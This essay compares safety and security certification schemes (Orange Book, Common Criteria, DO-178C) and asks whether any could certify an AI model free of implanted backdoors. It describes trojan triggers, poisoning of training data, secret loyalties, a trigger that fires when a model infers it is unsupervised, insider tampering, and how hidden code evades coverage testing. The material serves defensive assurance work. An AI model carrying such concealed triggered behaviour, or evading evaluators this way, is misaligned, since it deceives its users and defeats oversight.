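# Certifying the Process or the Product: What Safety and Security Certification Teaches About Backdoors in AI Models

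## What certification vouches for, and what counts as an implanted behaviour

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a system meets a specified standard. Aviation regulators certify airliners, government security agencies certify computers that will hold secrets, and testing laboratories certify consumer goods. Certification lets people rely on things they cannot examine themselves. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes safety certification as an assurance to society at large that putting a system into service poses no unacceptable risk of harm.

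Certifiers have disagreed for decades about what justifies certifying a system. Some rely mostly on how the makers built it, including who worked on it, which plans they followed and who reviewed what. Others want to see how the finished system performs. The disagreement now matters for AI models too, because governments and companies have begun to rely on them, and someone with access to a model's training could build in a behaviour that appears only on a secret signal. Whether a certificate could rule that out depends on which of the old arguments still hold for trained models.

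### Two kinds of evidence

An engineer who has to approve a new road bridge for traffic can check the welders' records, which list each welder's qualifications, the type of steel and the date of every inspection. From these the engineer learns whether competent people did the work in the approved way, but the records can be perfect even if the drawing specified the wrong steel. The engineer can also park a row of loaded lorries on the deck and measure how far it sags. This tests whether the bridge holds that weight today, though a good result gives little warning of a weld that will crack after ten winters.

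The welders' records are process evidence, which covers how people built a system and includes plans, reviews, access controls and build logs. The load test is product evidence, which comes from the finished system itself. For software, Rushby's examples of process evidence are the developers' qualifications and their adherence to coding standards. His examples of product evidence are tests and formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. In practice the line blurs a little, because a certifier rarely runs every test and more often reads a report of tests that somebody else ran. The results concern the product, but the certifier believes them on the basis of a signed report.

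Somebody also has to connect the evidence to a claim, and an assurance case does this in writing. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) defines it as an auditable document that offers "a convincing and sound argument for a claim on the basis of tangible evidence". For the bridge, the claim might be that it will carry forty-tonne lorries safely for its design life, and the evidence is the records and the load test. The argument is the reasoning that links the two, including the easily forgotten step that an hour under parked lorries is a fair guide to decades of moving traffic.

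"Sound" is a strong word here, since in logic a sound argument has only true premises, and nobody can be sure that every premise about a bridge is true. In practice, ISO/IEC/IEEE more modestly ask authors to state how confident they are and where doubt enters. Doubt can enter through the reasoning (whether parked lorries stand in for moving ones), the context (whether the test took place in mild weather) or the evidence (whether the welders filled in their records honestly). Doubt about the evidence matters most when the person supplying it may have something to hide.

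An assurance case can be well-formed and still be bad, because the international standard covers structure and terminology, while the quality of the contents depends on the people who write and review them. Rushby cites the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in 2006. An independent review found that its safety case, an assurance case about safety, was worthless.

Most standards call for both kinds of evidence. They typically list the processes to follow, the documents to produce, and the reviews, tests and analyses to carry out. Committee members presumably had an argument in mind when they chose this evidence, which is why Rushby regards a standard as a generic safety case for a whole class of systems, but they seldom write the argument down. He sees benefits in this arrangement, because a standard gathers a community's experience and sets a solid minimum. But if a particular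 system falls outside what the committee expected, nobody may notice, because the applicant only has to supply the evidence on the list.

The dispute, then, is over which evidence should decide when process and product evidence conflict. Every engineer would close a bridge whose deck sags too far, even if the welders' records were perfect. If the deck holds but half the records are missing, engineers might disagree. Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, in *On Software Certification*, favour product evidence. They note that certifiers assess a baby walker with precisely defined tests that have measurable outcomes, but assess software mainly by the process used to make it. In their view, reliable software needs the same kind of testing as the baby walker, with tests specific to the domain and perhaps to the single product. The comparison probably makes testing software look easier than it is. A laboratory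 can test the few ways a baby walker could hurt a child, but even a modest program accepts more possible inputs than anyone could run.

Kelly (2014) acknowledges in *Software Certification* that nobody can prove software safe in the setting where it will operate, so certifiers have to ask where their confidence comes from. Some find compliance with a standard sufficient, although the standards disagree with one another. Others build an assurance case and ignore the experience that the standards contain. He thinks sensible people combine the two. That advice is hard to dispute, but it does not settle what a certifier should do when either the standard or the assurance case is weak, and with AI models one of them may be very weak.

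### The claim about a model

A backdoor, or implanted behaviour, is behaviour that someone deliberately put into a system and concealed from its users or owners. Researchers use "trojan" to mean much the same thing. The trigger is the input or condition that activates the behaviour.

The clearest examples come from models that recognise images. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme in which testers produced 19,264 models, roughly half of which contained a trojan, and research teams competed to detect the trojans. In the early rounds the testers took pictures of objects such as traffic signs, pasted a red polygon onto some of them, and gave those pictures a false label. A model trained on the mixture classified ordinary pictures correctly and made the planted mistake when the polygon appeared.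 The testers then made the triggers more selective. They put the same polygon on other classes of object with the correct label, which taught the model to ignore it except on the chosen class. Some triggers worked only in the bottom left of the object, and others only in one colour. Another kind was a sepia tint over the whole picture, which defeated detection methods that searched for a compact patch.

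The trigger has to be rare, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its definition of a trojan. Otherwise, ordinary users would set it off and grow suspicious. A language model's trigger is easy to make rare, and it can be either an odd phrase or a situation. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a coding model that inserts exploitable bugs only when it encounters naming styles peculiar to US federal contractors. Reese and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which the trigger was the model's inference that no human was supervising it.

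*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines a secret loyalty as one that causes a model to covertly advance a particular party's interests while appearing to operate normally. The paper places fixed-trigger backdoors and secret loyalties on one spectrum, according to how wide a range of circumstances brings out the behaviour. At the far end, the behaviour needs almost no trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models are not capable of the most sophisticated version, in which a model schemes for its patron across many situations, though this may soon change.

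A certifier would therefore have to vouch that the model contains no behaviour someone deliberately put there and hid. Each part of this claim raises difficulties.

"No behaviour" covers every input the model could ever receive, including those that nobody thinks to try.

Whether a behaviour was implanted deliberately depends on how the model was made, and the finished model may not show this. Reese and colleagues found that when a network consistently misclassifies one category, it can be hard to tell a trojan from bad training, and that such false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. They also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that models acquire by accident when they learn a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of these as if they had been planted. Two models might have the same weakness, one through sabotage and one by accident,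 and an examiner with only the finished models might be unable to tell which was which. A buyer could reasonably fail a model for any exploitable weakness, whatever its origin, but certification would then have to show that the model has no exploitable weaknesses, which is harder than showing that nobody deliberately implanted one.

A behaviour can be hidden from users but known to the developer. In BackdoorAlign, a defence described by Reese and colleagues, a developer trains a model to respond safely whenever a secret string precedes the user's message. The developer does this on purpose, users never see the string, and the effect is benign, but it is still an implanted behaviour by the definition above. A certifier who wanted to allow it would need the developer to declare it, and that declaration is process evidence.

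### How a model is trained, and who can interfere

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, they feed the model enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and have it predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. A training program compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, to make later predictions slightly better. Developers then fine-tune the model on far less data of higher quality. NIST outlines one version of this stage, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as its example. The model first trains on example answers that people have assembled. People then compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model's weights are adjusted so that it produces answers the second model scores highly. The finished model is a file of weights.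 A training record, if the developer keeps one, is a log of the data, code, settings and intermediate states that led to that file.

An insider is a person with legitimate access to the development of a system who misuses that access. Outsiders can interfere too, but mainly during pre-training, because the text used there comes from public sources. Banerjee and Aarne cite "Pliny the Liberator", a security researcher who placed text in public code repositories that the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used for training. Users could afterwards bypass the model's safety restrictions. They also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. However, an outsider cannot control whether the planted text survives filtering or has the intended effect.

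Fine-tuning data is mostly private, so an attacker generally needs inside access to reach it. An insider can also study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet this data less strictly than public text because they expect attacks to come from outside. An insider could also alter the training process itself, which NIST counts as a form of model poisoning, or train a poisoned copy elsewhere and substitute it for the real weights. Banerjee and Aarne consider crude tampering with finished weights easy to spot, since the model performs much worse than copies saved earlier in training. To detect substitution, they recommend checksums, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file changes. A checksum can't detect poison added before it was computed.

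These insiders can be junior or senior. Junior engineers handle training data and weights every day, while executives can override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. Reese and colleagues mention press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged the training of a model by manipulating code. Few details are available, and the reports allege damage without mentioning a hidden trigger. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers acknowledge that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

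Nobody knows how often this happens. Reese and colleagues report no cases of real attackers using hidden triggers, and they found no coordinated attack when they ran the programme's detectors on models from public repositories. But Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks are already occurring, and their main example is Pliny's. Both claims can be true, because Pliny was a lone researcher, not a hostile state. The negative findings are only mildly reassuring, because the same programme concluded that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete.

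### Mistake and malice, code and weights

Safety standards were written to guard against mistakes. Rushby's example of a hazard is a fire in an aircraft's cargo hold. Designers add a system to detect and suppress the fire, then ask how that system might fail, and repeat the analysis at each lower level of the design. The environment can be harsh, and components can break at the worst moment, but these hazards are not designed to evade the safeguards. A backdoor is implanted deliberately, and whoever implants it may know exactly which tests the evaluators will run. Banerjee and Aarne sketch a backdoor that activates only when two triggers are present, one of which is a string that would never appear in a laboratory evaluation.

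Passed tests are weaker evidence against deliberate flaws than against ordinary ones. Ordinary flaws occur without regard to the test plan, so a long run of passes is some reason to think that few remain. An insider puts the flaw where the tests don't reach, so they would pass with or without it. Process evidence such as reviews and logs has a similar weakness, because it is good at catching honest people's lapses, but a dishonest welder signs the same form as an honest one. It is more reliable when one person cannot fake it alone, as with a log that nobody can edit or a change that needs a second person's approval. Unlike safety standards, security evaluation schemes such as the American Orange Book and its international successor, the Common Criteria, have been designed with deliberate attackers in mind from the beginning.

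The second difference is that a model's behaviour isn't written down as instructions a reviewer can read. A programmer writes instructions, and a reviewer can go through them line by line and ask which requirement each one serves. Suppose a login program contains a line that admits anyone who types a certain name. That line serves no requirement, so a careful reviewer has grounds to object to it. Reviewers do miss such lines, especially when the author has disguised them, but they can be found. In a model, a planted behaviour is spread through the same weights as everything else the model learned. Reese and colleagues call neural networks "essentially black boxes".

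An examiner can still find evidence of trojans in the weights. TrojAI's teams found statistical traces of them, most reliably in small models and where clean models were available for comparison, but the traces became statistically insignificant in large, complex models. An examiner who found a trojan would then have to remove it. A reviewer can remove a backdoor from a login program by deleting the offending line, but Reese and colleagues regard completely removing a trojan from a model without damaging its normal performance as an unsolved problem.

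## Security evaluation under the Orange Book and the Common Criteria

Until the late 1960s, American defence agencies protected secrets on a computer by locking the computer in a vault. That stopped working once a machine could serve many people at once, including some without a security clearance. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* gives the example of the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which mostly moved unclassified cargo and passengers but occasionally had to classify a mission. It wanted to process the classified information on mainframes that uncleared people also used. A Pentagon task force reported in 1970 that the technology of the day could not do this safely.

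Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that as a trainee at a research company in the mid-1960s, he and some colleagues wrote a small program that took over the operating system and rearranged other users' programs to make room for their own. They only wanted their work to run sooner. The staff eventually introduced passwords and audit logs, but the hardware had no protected memory, so any program could reach the log files. This made the logs poor evidence, because the users they recorded could rewrite them.

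In 1972 a panel of experts proposed to the Air Force that a single component, which they called a reference monitor, check every attempt by a program to read or change data. It had to resist tampering, be impossible for programs to bypass, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. The government first paid research contractors to build such systems. In the late 1970s it decided instead to write criteria that commercial manufacturers could build to. The DoD Computer Security Center issued these in 1983 as the *Department of Defense Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book because of its cover. A revised edition, *DoD Standard 5200.28*, has a foreword signed in December 1985.

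The Center, which belonged to the National Security Agency, rated products without regard to where anyone would use them. Whether an agency could use a product for a particular classified job was a separate decision. The Center reserved the word "certification" for the evaluation behind that decision, although its product ratings were also certificates in the ordinary sense.

### The classes from D to A1

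The Center graded systems in seven classes, from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1, the highest. Each step up required more security features, more assurance or both. Features are things a system can do, such as checking a password. Assurance is the reason to believe that the features are there and work as intended. Evaluators concentrated on the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that enforces the security rules. Everything outside it counted as an application.

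Class D was for systems that were evaluated but failed to qualify for a higher class. C1 suited cooperating users who handled data of the same sensitivity. The developer had to test that the security functions worked as the manuals claimed and that there was no obvious way around them, then submit the test plan, the results and a short description of the design. C2 added individual logins and a protected audit trail, so that an administrator could trace an action to one person.

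B1 introduced labels. Every file and running program carried a security level, and the system enforced two rules that users could not override. A program could read a file only if the program's level was at least as high as the file's, and it could write to a file only if the file's level was at least as high as the program's. The second rule protected against Trojan horses, programs that hide harmful behavior behind a useful function. For example, if an analyst with Top Secret clearance runs a text editor that secretly copies whatever it reads into an unclassified file, the system blocks the copy.

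B1 also required a much more extensive search for flaws. A team that thoroughly understood the trusted computing base had to analyse its design documents, source code and object code (the form of the program that the machine runs), looking for flaws that would let an outside program read, change or delete protected data. The developer had to fix each flaw and test again.

At B2 the developer had to supply a formal model of the security rules, a proof that the model was consistent with its axioms, and a complete description of how the trusted computing base behaved towards the programs around it. The developer also had to look for covert storage channels and measure or estimate how fast each one could leak information. A covert channel is a way to pass information through something not designed for communication. For example, a program with access to secrets might fill and empty a shared disk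 in a pattern that a program without access could read by checking how much space was left.

B2 also introduced a requirement for configuration management. The developer had to control every change to the design documents, source code and running code, and have tools for comparing each newly built version with the previous one to check that only the intended changes had been made.

B3 was mostly about simplicity. Developers had to remove any code not needed for security from the trusted computing base and extend their search for covert channels to every kind. A system could pass only if testers found no design flaws and no more than a few correctable mistakes in the implementation.

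A1 required the same security functions as B3 but stronger evidence that the system implemented them correctly. The developer wrote a formal specification of the design in a mathematical language and showed that it agreed with the model of the security rules, using formal proof wherever tools existed. Someone then had to match the parts of the specification to the parts of the source code, usually by hand. Configuration management now covered the whole life of the system, and physical and procedural safeguards had to protect the master copies. A1 also required trusted distribution, which meant procedures to assure customers that the software, firmware and hardware updates they received were exactly what the master copies specified.

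Even at A1, nobody had to prove anything about the code itself. The proof linked the rules to the design, and people used informal arguments to link the design to the code.

The Center's rationale, reprinted in *The Rainbow Books*, the series that includes the Orange Book, explains why evidence shifted from tests to design analysis in the higher classes. When a manufacturer adds security to an existing system, the trusted computing base spreads over most of the system, and evaluators can judge it only by testing. Testing can never be exhaustive, so such systems had to stay in the lower classes. A system built around a small trusted core could be analyzed as well as tested, and the Center thought it reasonable to use one where the risks were higher.

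This argument is strong whether flaws are accidental or planted, but it depends on the system having a core that people can read.

### Two kinds of malicious programmer

The Center took malicious programmers seriously, but it treated those who wrote applications very differently from those who wrote the trusted computing base.

From B1 upwards, the Orange Book's label rules were meant to contain whatever a hostile application tried to do with classified data, so evaluators did not need to inspect the application or know who had written it. The remaining risk was covert channels, so evaluators searched for them carefully at the higher classes.

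The Center required that the trusted computing base be protected against unauthorised changes throughout the system's life. The B2 comparison tools could reveal a change slipped into a new version. At A1, safeguards on the master copies made tampering at the factory harder, and trusted distribution made tampering in transit harder. These measures are aimed at people who alter the code without permission, and do much less about the programmer who writes it, whose changes are authorised. Colleagues on the analysis team might notice a planted flaw, but the team was instructed to find ways in for programs outside the trusted computing base, with no mention of a programmer trying to hide a flaw. The danger was already known, because Air Force testers had planted a trap door in the Multics operating system.

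The Orange Book does address the malicious author, but in a section called "Beyond Class (A1)", which describes hopes for the future. The section envisages a trusted design environment, a secure facility where only cleared people would design the trusted computing base. It also calls for proofs that extend to the source code and for attention to whether the compilers and other tools are correct. Lipner reports that earlier drafts included a class A2, which required source code verification and a team of cleared developers. The published version reduced it to this speculative section.

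Most of that section concerns techniques that did not yet exist in usable form, but military agencies already vetted staff. A Pentagon manual quoted in the Orange Book required clearances for people who developed programs for use with classified material. The requirement probably dropped out of the criteria because commercial manufacturers, who sold the same operating system to banks and universities, would have found it very hard to meet. Lipner gives no reason, so this is a guess.

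### The Yellow Book's price for trust

The Orange Book graded products, but an agency still had to know which grade it needed. The DoD Computer Security Center's *Computer Security Requirements* (1985), known as the Yellow Book, answered with a small calculation. An agency rated the most sensitive data on the system and the least cleared user, then subtracted the second rating from the first:

risk index = rating of the most sensitive data − rating of the least cleared user

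Top Secret data rates 5, a Secret clearance rates 3 and a Confidential clearance rates 2. If everyone on a Top Secret system has at least a Secret clearance, the index is 2 and the agency needs a B2 system. Letting in people with only a Confidential clearance raises the index to 3. The Center considered an index of 5 or more, which would include a Top Secret system with uncleared users, beyond the technology of the time, so agencies in that position had to add physical, personnel or administrative protection.

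At an index of 3 or 4, the required class also depended on who had written the applications. In a closed environment, the application developers had enough clearance to support an acceptable presumption that they had not introduced malicious logic, the Center's term for hardware or software deliberately included to cause harm. Configuration control also had to protect the applications against such logic before and during operation. If either condition failed, the environment was open. Developers of a system holding Top Secret data needed only a Secret clearance.

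| Risk index | Minimum class, open environment | Minimum class, closed environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B1 | B1 |
| 2 | B2 | B2 |
| 3 | B3 | B2 |
| 4 | A1 | B3 |
| 5 to 7 | Beyond the technology of the time | Beyond the technology of the time |

In the two middle rows, process evidence (cleared developers and controlled changes) lowered the assurance class required of the underlying system by exactly one. At an index of 4, for example, an agency that vetted its application developers could use a system without A1's formal specification and trusted distribution. Vetting made no difference at indices below those rows, and above them it could not make up for the weakness of the technology.

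The DoD Computer Security Center presented these classes as the minimum it believed adequate, so they rest on expert judgement rather than measurement. Its *Technical Rationale Behind CSC-STD-003-85* (1985) adds that a large volume of highly sensitive data, or a large number of users with the lowest clearance, might justify a higher class. The Yellow Book considers the clearances of application developers but has no column for a trusted computing base written by people without clearance. Anyone who relied on it therefore had to assume that the people who wrote the trusted computing base were honest or that the evaluators would catch them.

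### Why the scheme ended

The Center's staff expected manufacturers to get their existing products rated C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build the B2 to A1 systems that the military really wanted. Staff nicknamed B1 "training wheels". Little of this happened, according to Lipner, who reviewed the criteria while working for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment. His yearly counts for 1984 to 1998 add up to 76 completed evaluations, of which 60 were at C2 or B1 and only four were at A1. The number of distinct products was smaller still, because some were evaluated several times in successive versions.

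Lipner attributes the shortage of systems in the high evaluation classes mainly to weak demand. Digital cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because it thought the market was too small, and IBM gave its B2 operating system to a consulting company instead of continuing to sell it. Private customers did not want label rules at all. Even the military found them awkward. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment with electronic messages, a system that strictly followed the formal security model was almost unusable. Designers could grant exceptions to certain trusted programs, but every exception weakened the guarantee the mathematics was supposed to give.

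At the lower classes, the difficulty was interpreting the criteria. One draft had named real systems as examples of each class, but the final version left them out, and the evaluators who applied the text had not written it. IBM's access-control product RACF, which a draft had named as a candidate for C2, received a C1 in its 1984 evaluation. The obstacle appears to have been a rule that new files must not expose data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that enforcing it would slow the system too much. From 1985, evaluators and manufacturers argued over the meaning of the criteria in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries. According to a former employee of one manufacturer, evaluators invented an interpretation when a system did not match their idea of how a product should work.

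The disputes over documentation are the most informative about process evidence. The Orange Book required very little design documentation at C2 and B1, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted on much more because they could not otherwise understand the systems well enough to judge them. Their worry was reasonable, but manufacturers responded by hiring people to write design documents for the evaluators, which the programmers who built the products did not use. A design document written afterwards to satisfy an evaluator may describe the product accurately, but unlike one that people built the system from, it shows nothing about how the product was built.

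The Center tried to revive demand with the slogan "C2 by '92" and a policy that agencies handling national security information should use C2 systems. Evaluations at the lower classes increased, but no manufacturer started a new system for B2 or above. Because the Center accepted only American manufacturers, other countries had set up their own schemes by then, and companies that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for evaluation twice. The Common Criteria replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart at the end of the 1990s.

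Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, and he blames it for drawing researchers into unproductive work. His view is partly a manufacturer's, since he worked for one that lost its investment. He also concedes that the scheme probably pushed companies to include basic access controls. Too few products went through high-assurance evaluation to show whether it would have worked. The scheme was tested mainly at the low classes, where it produced many documents of doubtful value.

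### The Common Criteria

The Common Criteria separate what a product should do from how thoroughly evaluators check it. The developer writes a security target, which lists the security functions claimed for one product, and chooses an evaluation assurance level from 1 to 7. At level 1, evaluators test the functions against a basic description and look for publicly known weaknesses. By level 4, they also study the design in some detail and examine part of the source code. Level 4 is about as high as a manufacturer can expect to take an existing commercial product without rebuilding it. Levels 5 and 6 require more precise, partly formal descriptions of the design. Level 7 requires formal descriptions and resembles the Orange Book's class A1. As the level rises, evaluators also assume a more capable attacker when they look for vulnerabilities.

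These requirements mostly concern the product and its design, but another group covers the product's life cycle. From level 3, development security covers the physical, procedural and personnel measures that protect the design and code where people work on them. Configuration management requires a unique label for the product at level 1, and higher levels add controls that allow only authorised changes. From level 2, the developer must describe how the product is kept intact during delivery, and from level 4 must use well-defined development tools and document them.

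Sorted by kind of evidence, the main demands of the two schemes look like this:

| Demand | Orange Book | Common Criteria | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of security functions | From C1 | From level 1 | Product |
| Search for exploitable flaws | Obvious flaws at C1, by an expert team from B1 | From level 1, against stronger attackers at higher levels | Product |
| Examination of source code | From B1 | From level 4 | Product |
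| Covert-channel analysis | From B2 | No separate requirement | Product |
| Formal specification of the design | A1 | Level 7 | Product, but only as far as the code matches the design |
| Configuration management | From B2 | From level 1, in simple form | Process |
| Controlled delivery | A1 | From level 2 | Process |
| Secure development site and staff | Master copies at A1, cleared designers only "beyond A1" | From level 3 | Process |
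| Control of development tools | "Beyond A1" | From level 4 | Process |

The Orange Book left vetted staff and trustworthy tools for a future class above its highest existing one, while the Common Criteria require something similar at their middle assurance levels. The Common Criteria requirement is much less demanding than a government clearance for every designer, since the developer proposes the personnel measures and the evaluators check that staff follow them.

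For the first few years, Lipner writes, Common Criteria evaluations felt much like the old ones, with heavy design documentation and frequent rulings on what the text meant. Doubts grew as independent researchers showed that evaluated products did no better under attack than others. The scheme's members eventually decided that detailed examinations based on this documentation brought no benefit. They turned to protection profiles, each of which sets out the security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. A profile can narrowly specify the required features and the tests that will confirm they work. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems, the Center's original business, did not provide enough security to justify their cost.

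This was a shift towards a narrow kind of product evidence. It makes evaluations cheaper and easier to repeat, and two laboratories are more likely to reach the same verdict. But it is probably a step backwards for dealing with implanted behaviour. A profile's tests show that the required features are present but not that nothing else is, so a login program with a backdoor could pass them all. The members' decision also did not rest on evidence that every kind of process control is useless. They had been disappointed by documentation, which is different from a vetted workforce or a locked master copy.

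The current edition, CC:2022, supports both approaches. It keeps the seven levels as ready-made packages and adds a framework for profiles that come with their own evaluation methods. In the European Union, EUCC, a voluntary scheme based on the Common Criteria, has applied since February 2025 and replaces the member states' separate national schemes. Its certificates come at two levels, "substantial" and "high", which differ largely in how capable an attacker the evaluators assumed.

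### Applying the schemes to model weights

Controlled delivery transfers to AI models almost unchanged. A customer can compare a checksum of the received weights with the checksum of the master copy, just as an A1 customer could confirm that an update matched the developer's original. In both cases, the check detects substitution during delivery but not a backdoor already in the master.

Personnel vetting transfers to AI models too, and if anything it matters more, because nobody can review weights line by line. A developer could meet the Yellow Book's two conditions for a closed environment during fine-tuning by clearing the people who prepare the data and controlling every change to it. But the people who wrote the public text used in pre-training also help determine what the model does, much as application developers once did, and nobody has vetted them or even knows who most of them are.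 By the Center's definition, a model trained on such text comes from an open environment, however carefully the company screens its own employees.

A company could close the gap by using only vetted data, but its model would be much less capable. If it instead filtered the public text thoroughly and treated the filtering as its configuration control, it would satisfy only one of the two conditions. The presumption that a clearance supports is also only as strong as the vetting behind it.

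Configuration management partly transfers to AI models. A developer can log and review every change to the training code and datasets, because people can read them. The B2 requirement to compare each new version with the last is harder to apply to the trained model. A programmer who changes ten lines of code can show that the other lines are identical, but further training may slightly alter nearly every weight, and a reviewer cannot tell from the differences whether only the intended behaviour has changed.

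The Center's way of handling hostile applications might also help. An organisation could treat the model as an untrusted application and surround it with a small trusted system that controls which files it can read and where it can send data. Evaluators could then apply the old methods to that system. This limits theft and leaks, but it doesn't prevent harmful content in the answers the model is supposed to give. For example, a coding assistant with a planted tendency to write exploitable bugs would still put them in the code that users ask for.

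The formal part of the scheme does not transfer to language models. At A1, people matched the source code to the specification, and code that served no part of it was suspect. This requires a complete specification and an implementation with parts that people can match to it, and a language model has neither. Developers train models largely because nobody can write down the right response to every possible request, and the weights do not divide into pieces with separate purposes. Developers can write a partial specification, for example that a model should refuse certain requests, and test against it. But this leaves much of the model's behaviour unspecified, and if someone implants a behaviour there, the evaluator has no document that rules it out.

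## Aviation software under DO-178C and the rules for trained components

The Orange Book required its closest match between specification and code only for class A1, which very few products reached. Aviation regulators have asked for something comparable on ordinary commercial products since the 1990s. RTCA, an American standards body, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published the current rules, DO-178C, in 2011. Manufacturers may propose other methods, but they usually get airliner software approved by meeting DO-178C.

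Unlike the Orange Book's evaluators, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves software only as part of a specific product. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, suspect this is wise, because nobody can judge whether the evidence for software is adequate without knowing the project's details.

### Levels and objectives

Before anyone writes code, engineers assess how a software failure could affect the aircraft. The most severe possible effect determines the software's level, from Level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where failure would have no effect on safety.

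The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet. An objective is a statement that the developer must show to be true, for example that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. The developer can largely choose how to show this, if the regulator agrees. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* counts 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at B, 63 at C and 26 at D. Level E has none.

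For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking. From Level B upwards, for instance, a second person must confirm that the algorithms are accurate, that the source code complies with the detailed requirements and that the tests exercised enough of the code. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but many more of its objectives require a second person. The rule exists because an author who misreads a requirement while writing the code will probably misread it again while checking. It also hinders a dishonest author, unless the checker is an accomplice.

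### Tracing and testing

The aircraft's designers give the software team system requirements. The team turns these into high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from.

Developers then trace the links in both directions. They check downward that every requirement has code that implements it, to find anything missing, and upward that every piece of code has a requirement that explains it, to find anything extra. The upward check is the one that helps against a backdoor. It covers source code only at Level C and above, because Level D does not require developers to verify the detailed design.

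DO-178C calls a requirement derived if it doesn't come from a higher-level requirement. For example, a programmer may decide that the software should read a sensor fifty times a second, although nobody asked for that rate. The developer has to send derived requirements to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system.

Testers write their tests from the requirements, include both normal and abnormal inputs, and run some of the tests on the actual flight computer. Then they measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. The order matters because a tester who started from the code and wrote a test to reach every line could get full coverage of a program containing functions that no requirement calls for. When the tests come from the requirements, a line that no test reaches is either poorly tested or there for some reason other than the requirements.

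### Coverage of "A and (B or C)"

Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing by directing engine thrust forwards. Suppose a simplified program may open them only if the pilot has selected reverse thrust (A), and either the landing gear is carrying the aircraft's weight (B) or the wheels are spinning (C). The program opens the reversers if "A and (B or C)" is true. Here are four tests:

| Test | A: reverse selected | B: weight on gear | C: wheels spinning | Reversers open? |
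|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Level C requires statement coverage, which means the tests must run every instruction at least once. Test 1 is enough because it runs the instruction that opens the reversers.

Level B adds decision coverage, which requires the tests to make every decision come out both true and false. Tests 1 and 2 achieve this. However, if a programmer forgot about the wheels and wrote "A and B", the code would still pass both tests.

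Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. The tests must show that changing each condition alone can change the outcome. Tests 1 and 2 show this for A, tests 1 and 3 for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Code that leaves out the wheels condition now fails test 4. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

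MC/DC can miss a misplaced bracket. If a programmer wrote "(A and B) or C" by mistake, the code would pass all four tests, but the reversers would open during take-off as soon as the wheels turned. A test with the wheels spinning and no reverse thrust selected would catch the mistake. A tester working from the requirement ought to think of that test, but full coverage doesn't guarantee that they did.

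### A hidden branch

Suppose a malicious programmer adds a few lines to the program, which already receives a 32-bit maintenance code from ground equipment. The new lines open the thrust reversers whenever that code equals one secret number. There are about 4.3 billion possible codes, and the testers have no reason to try the secret one, so every test passes.

The coverage report still shows that the tests never ran the hidden lines, and DO-178C requires the developer to account for every such gap. A test or a requirement may be missing. The code may also be meant for another version of the aircraft, in which case the developer must show that it can't run by accident on this one. If the code has no purpose, the developer must remove it. An analyst who looks for a requirement behind the hidden lines won't find one, and can ask the programmer what they are for.

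Structural coverage analysis can expose a backdoor even if no tester guesses the secret number that triggers it. If the tests never trigger the backdoor, the analysis reports its code as unexecuted. The committee that wrote DO-178C designed this method to catch mistakes, but it also catches this kind of sabotage.

A cleverer programmer could add the check for the secret number to an existing decision instead of writing new lines. The program would open the reversers if "(A and (B or C)) or D" is true, where D means that the maintenance code equals the secret number. Tests 1 to 4 still run every statement and still make the decision both true and false. Only MC/DC reveals a gap, because no test shows D changing the outcome.

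| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Required coverage | Coverage reveals the separate branch? | Coverage reveals the added condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | MC/DC | Yes | Yes |
| B | Hazardous | Decision | Yes | No |
| C | Major | Statement | Yes | No |
| D | Minor | None | No | No |

At Levels B and C, a reviewer comparing the source code with the detailed requirements might still notice the added condition.

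The programmer could also get around coverage at any level, for example by writing a derived requirement that lets ground crew open the reversers by sending a certain code. The lines would then have a requirement and a test, and only the safety engineers, who must see every derived requirement, would be likely to ask why the code also works in flight.

The programmer could also hide the behaviour in data. If the program looks up a value in a table with 65,536 entries, the same instruction reads whichever entry is needed, so a single test covers that instruction. The coverage report would not show that an entry was false. DO-178C requires the developer to verify certain data files that the software loads, but someone has to check the individual entries.

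### The argument behind the standard

DO-178C lists objectives but mostly leaves out the reasons for them. Starting in 2012, NASA researchers working with the FAA tried to reconstruct the argument that its committee must have had in mind. They stayed as close to the text as they could and avoided guessing at reasons. The FAA's former chief scientist for software reviewed their early drafts.

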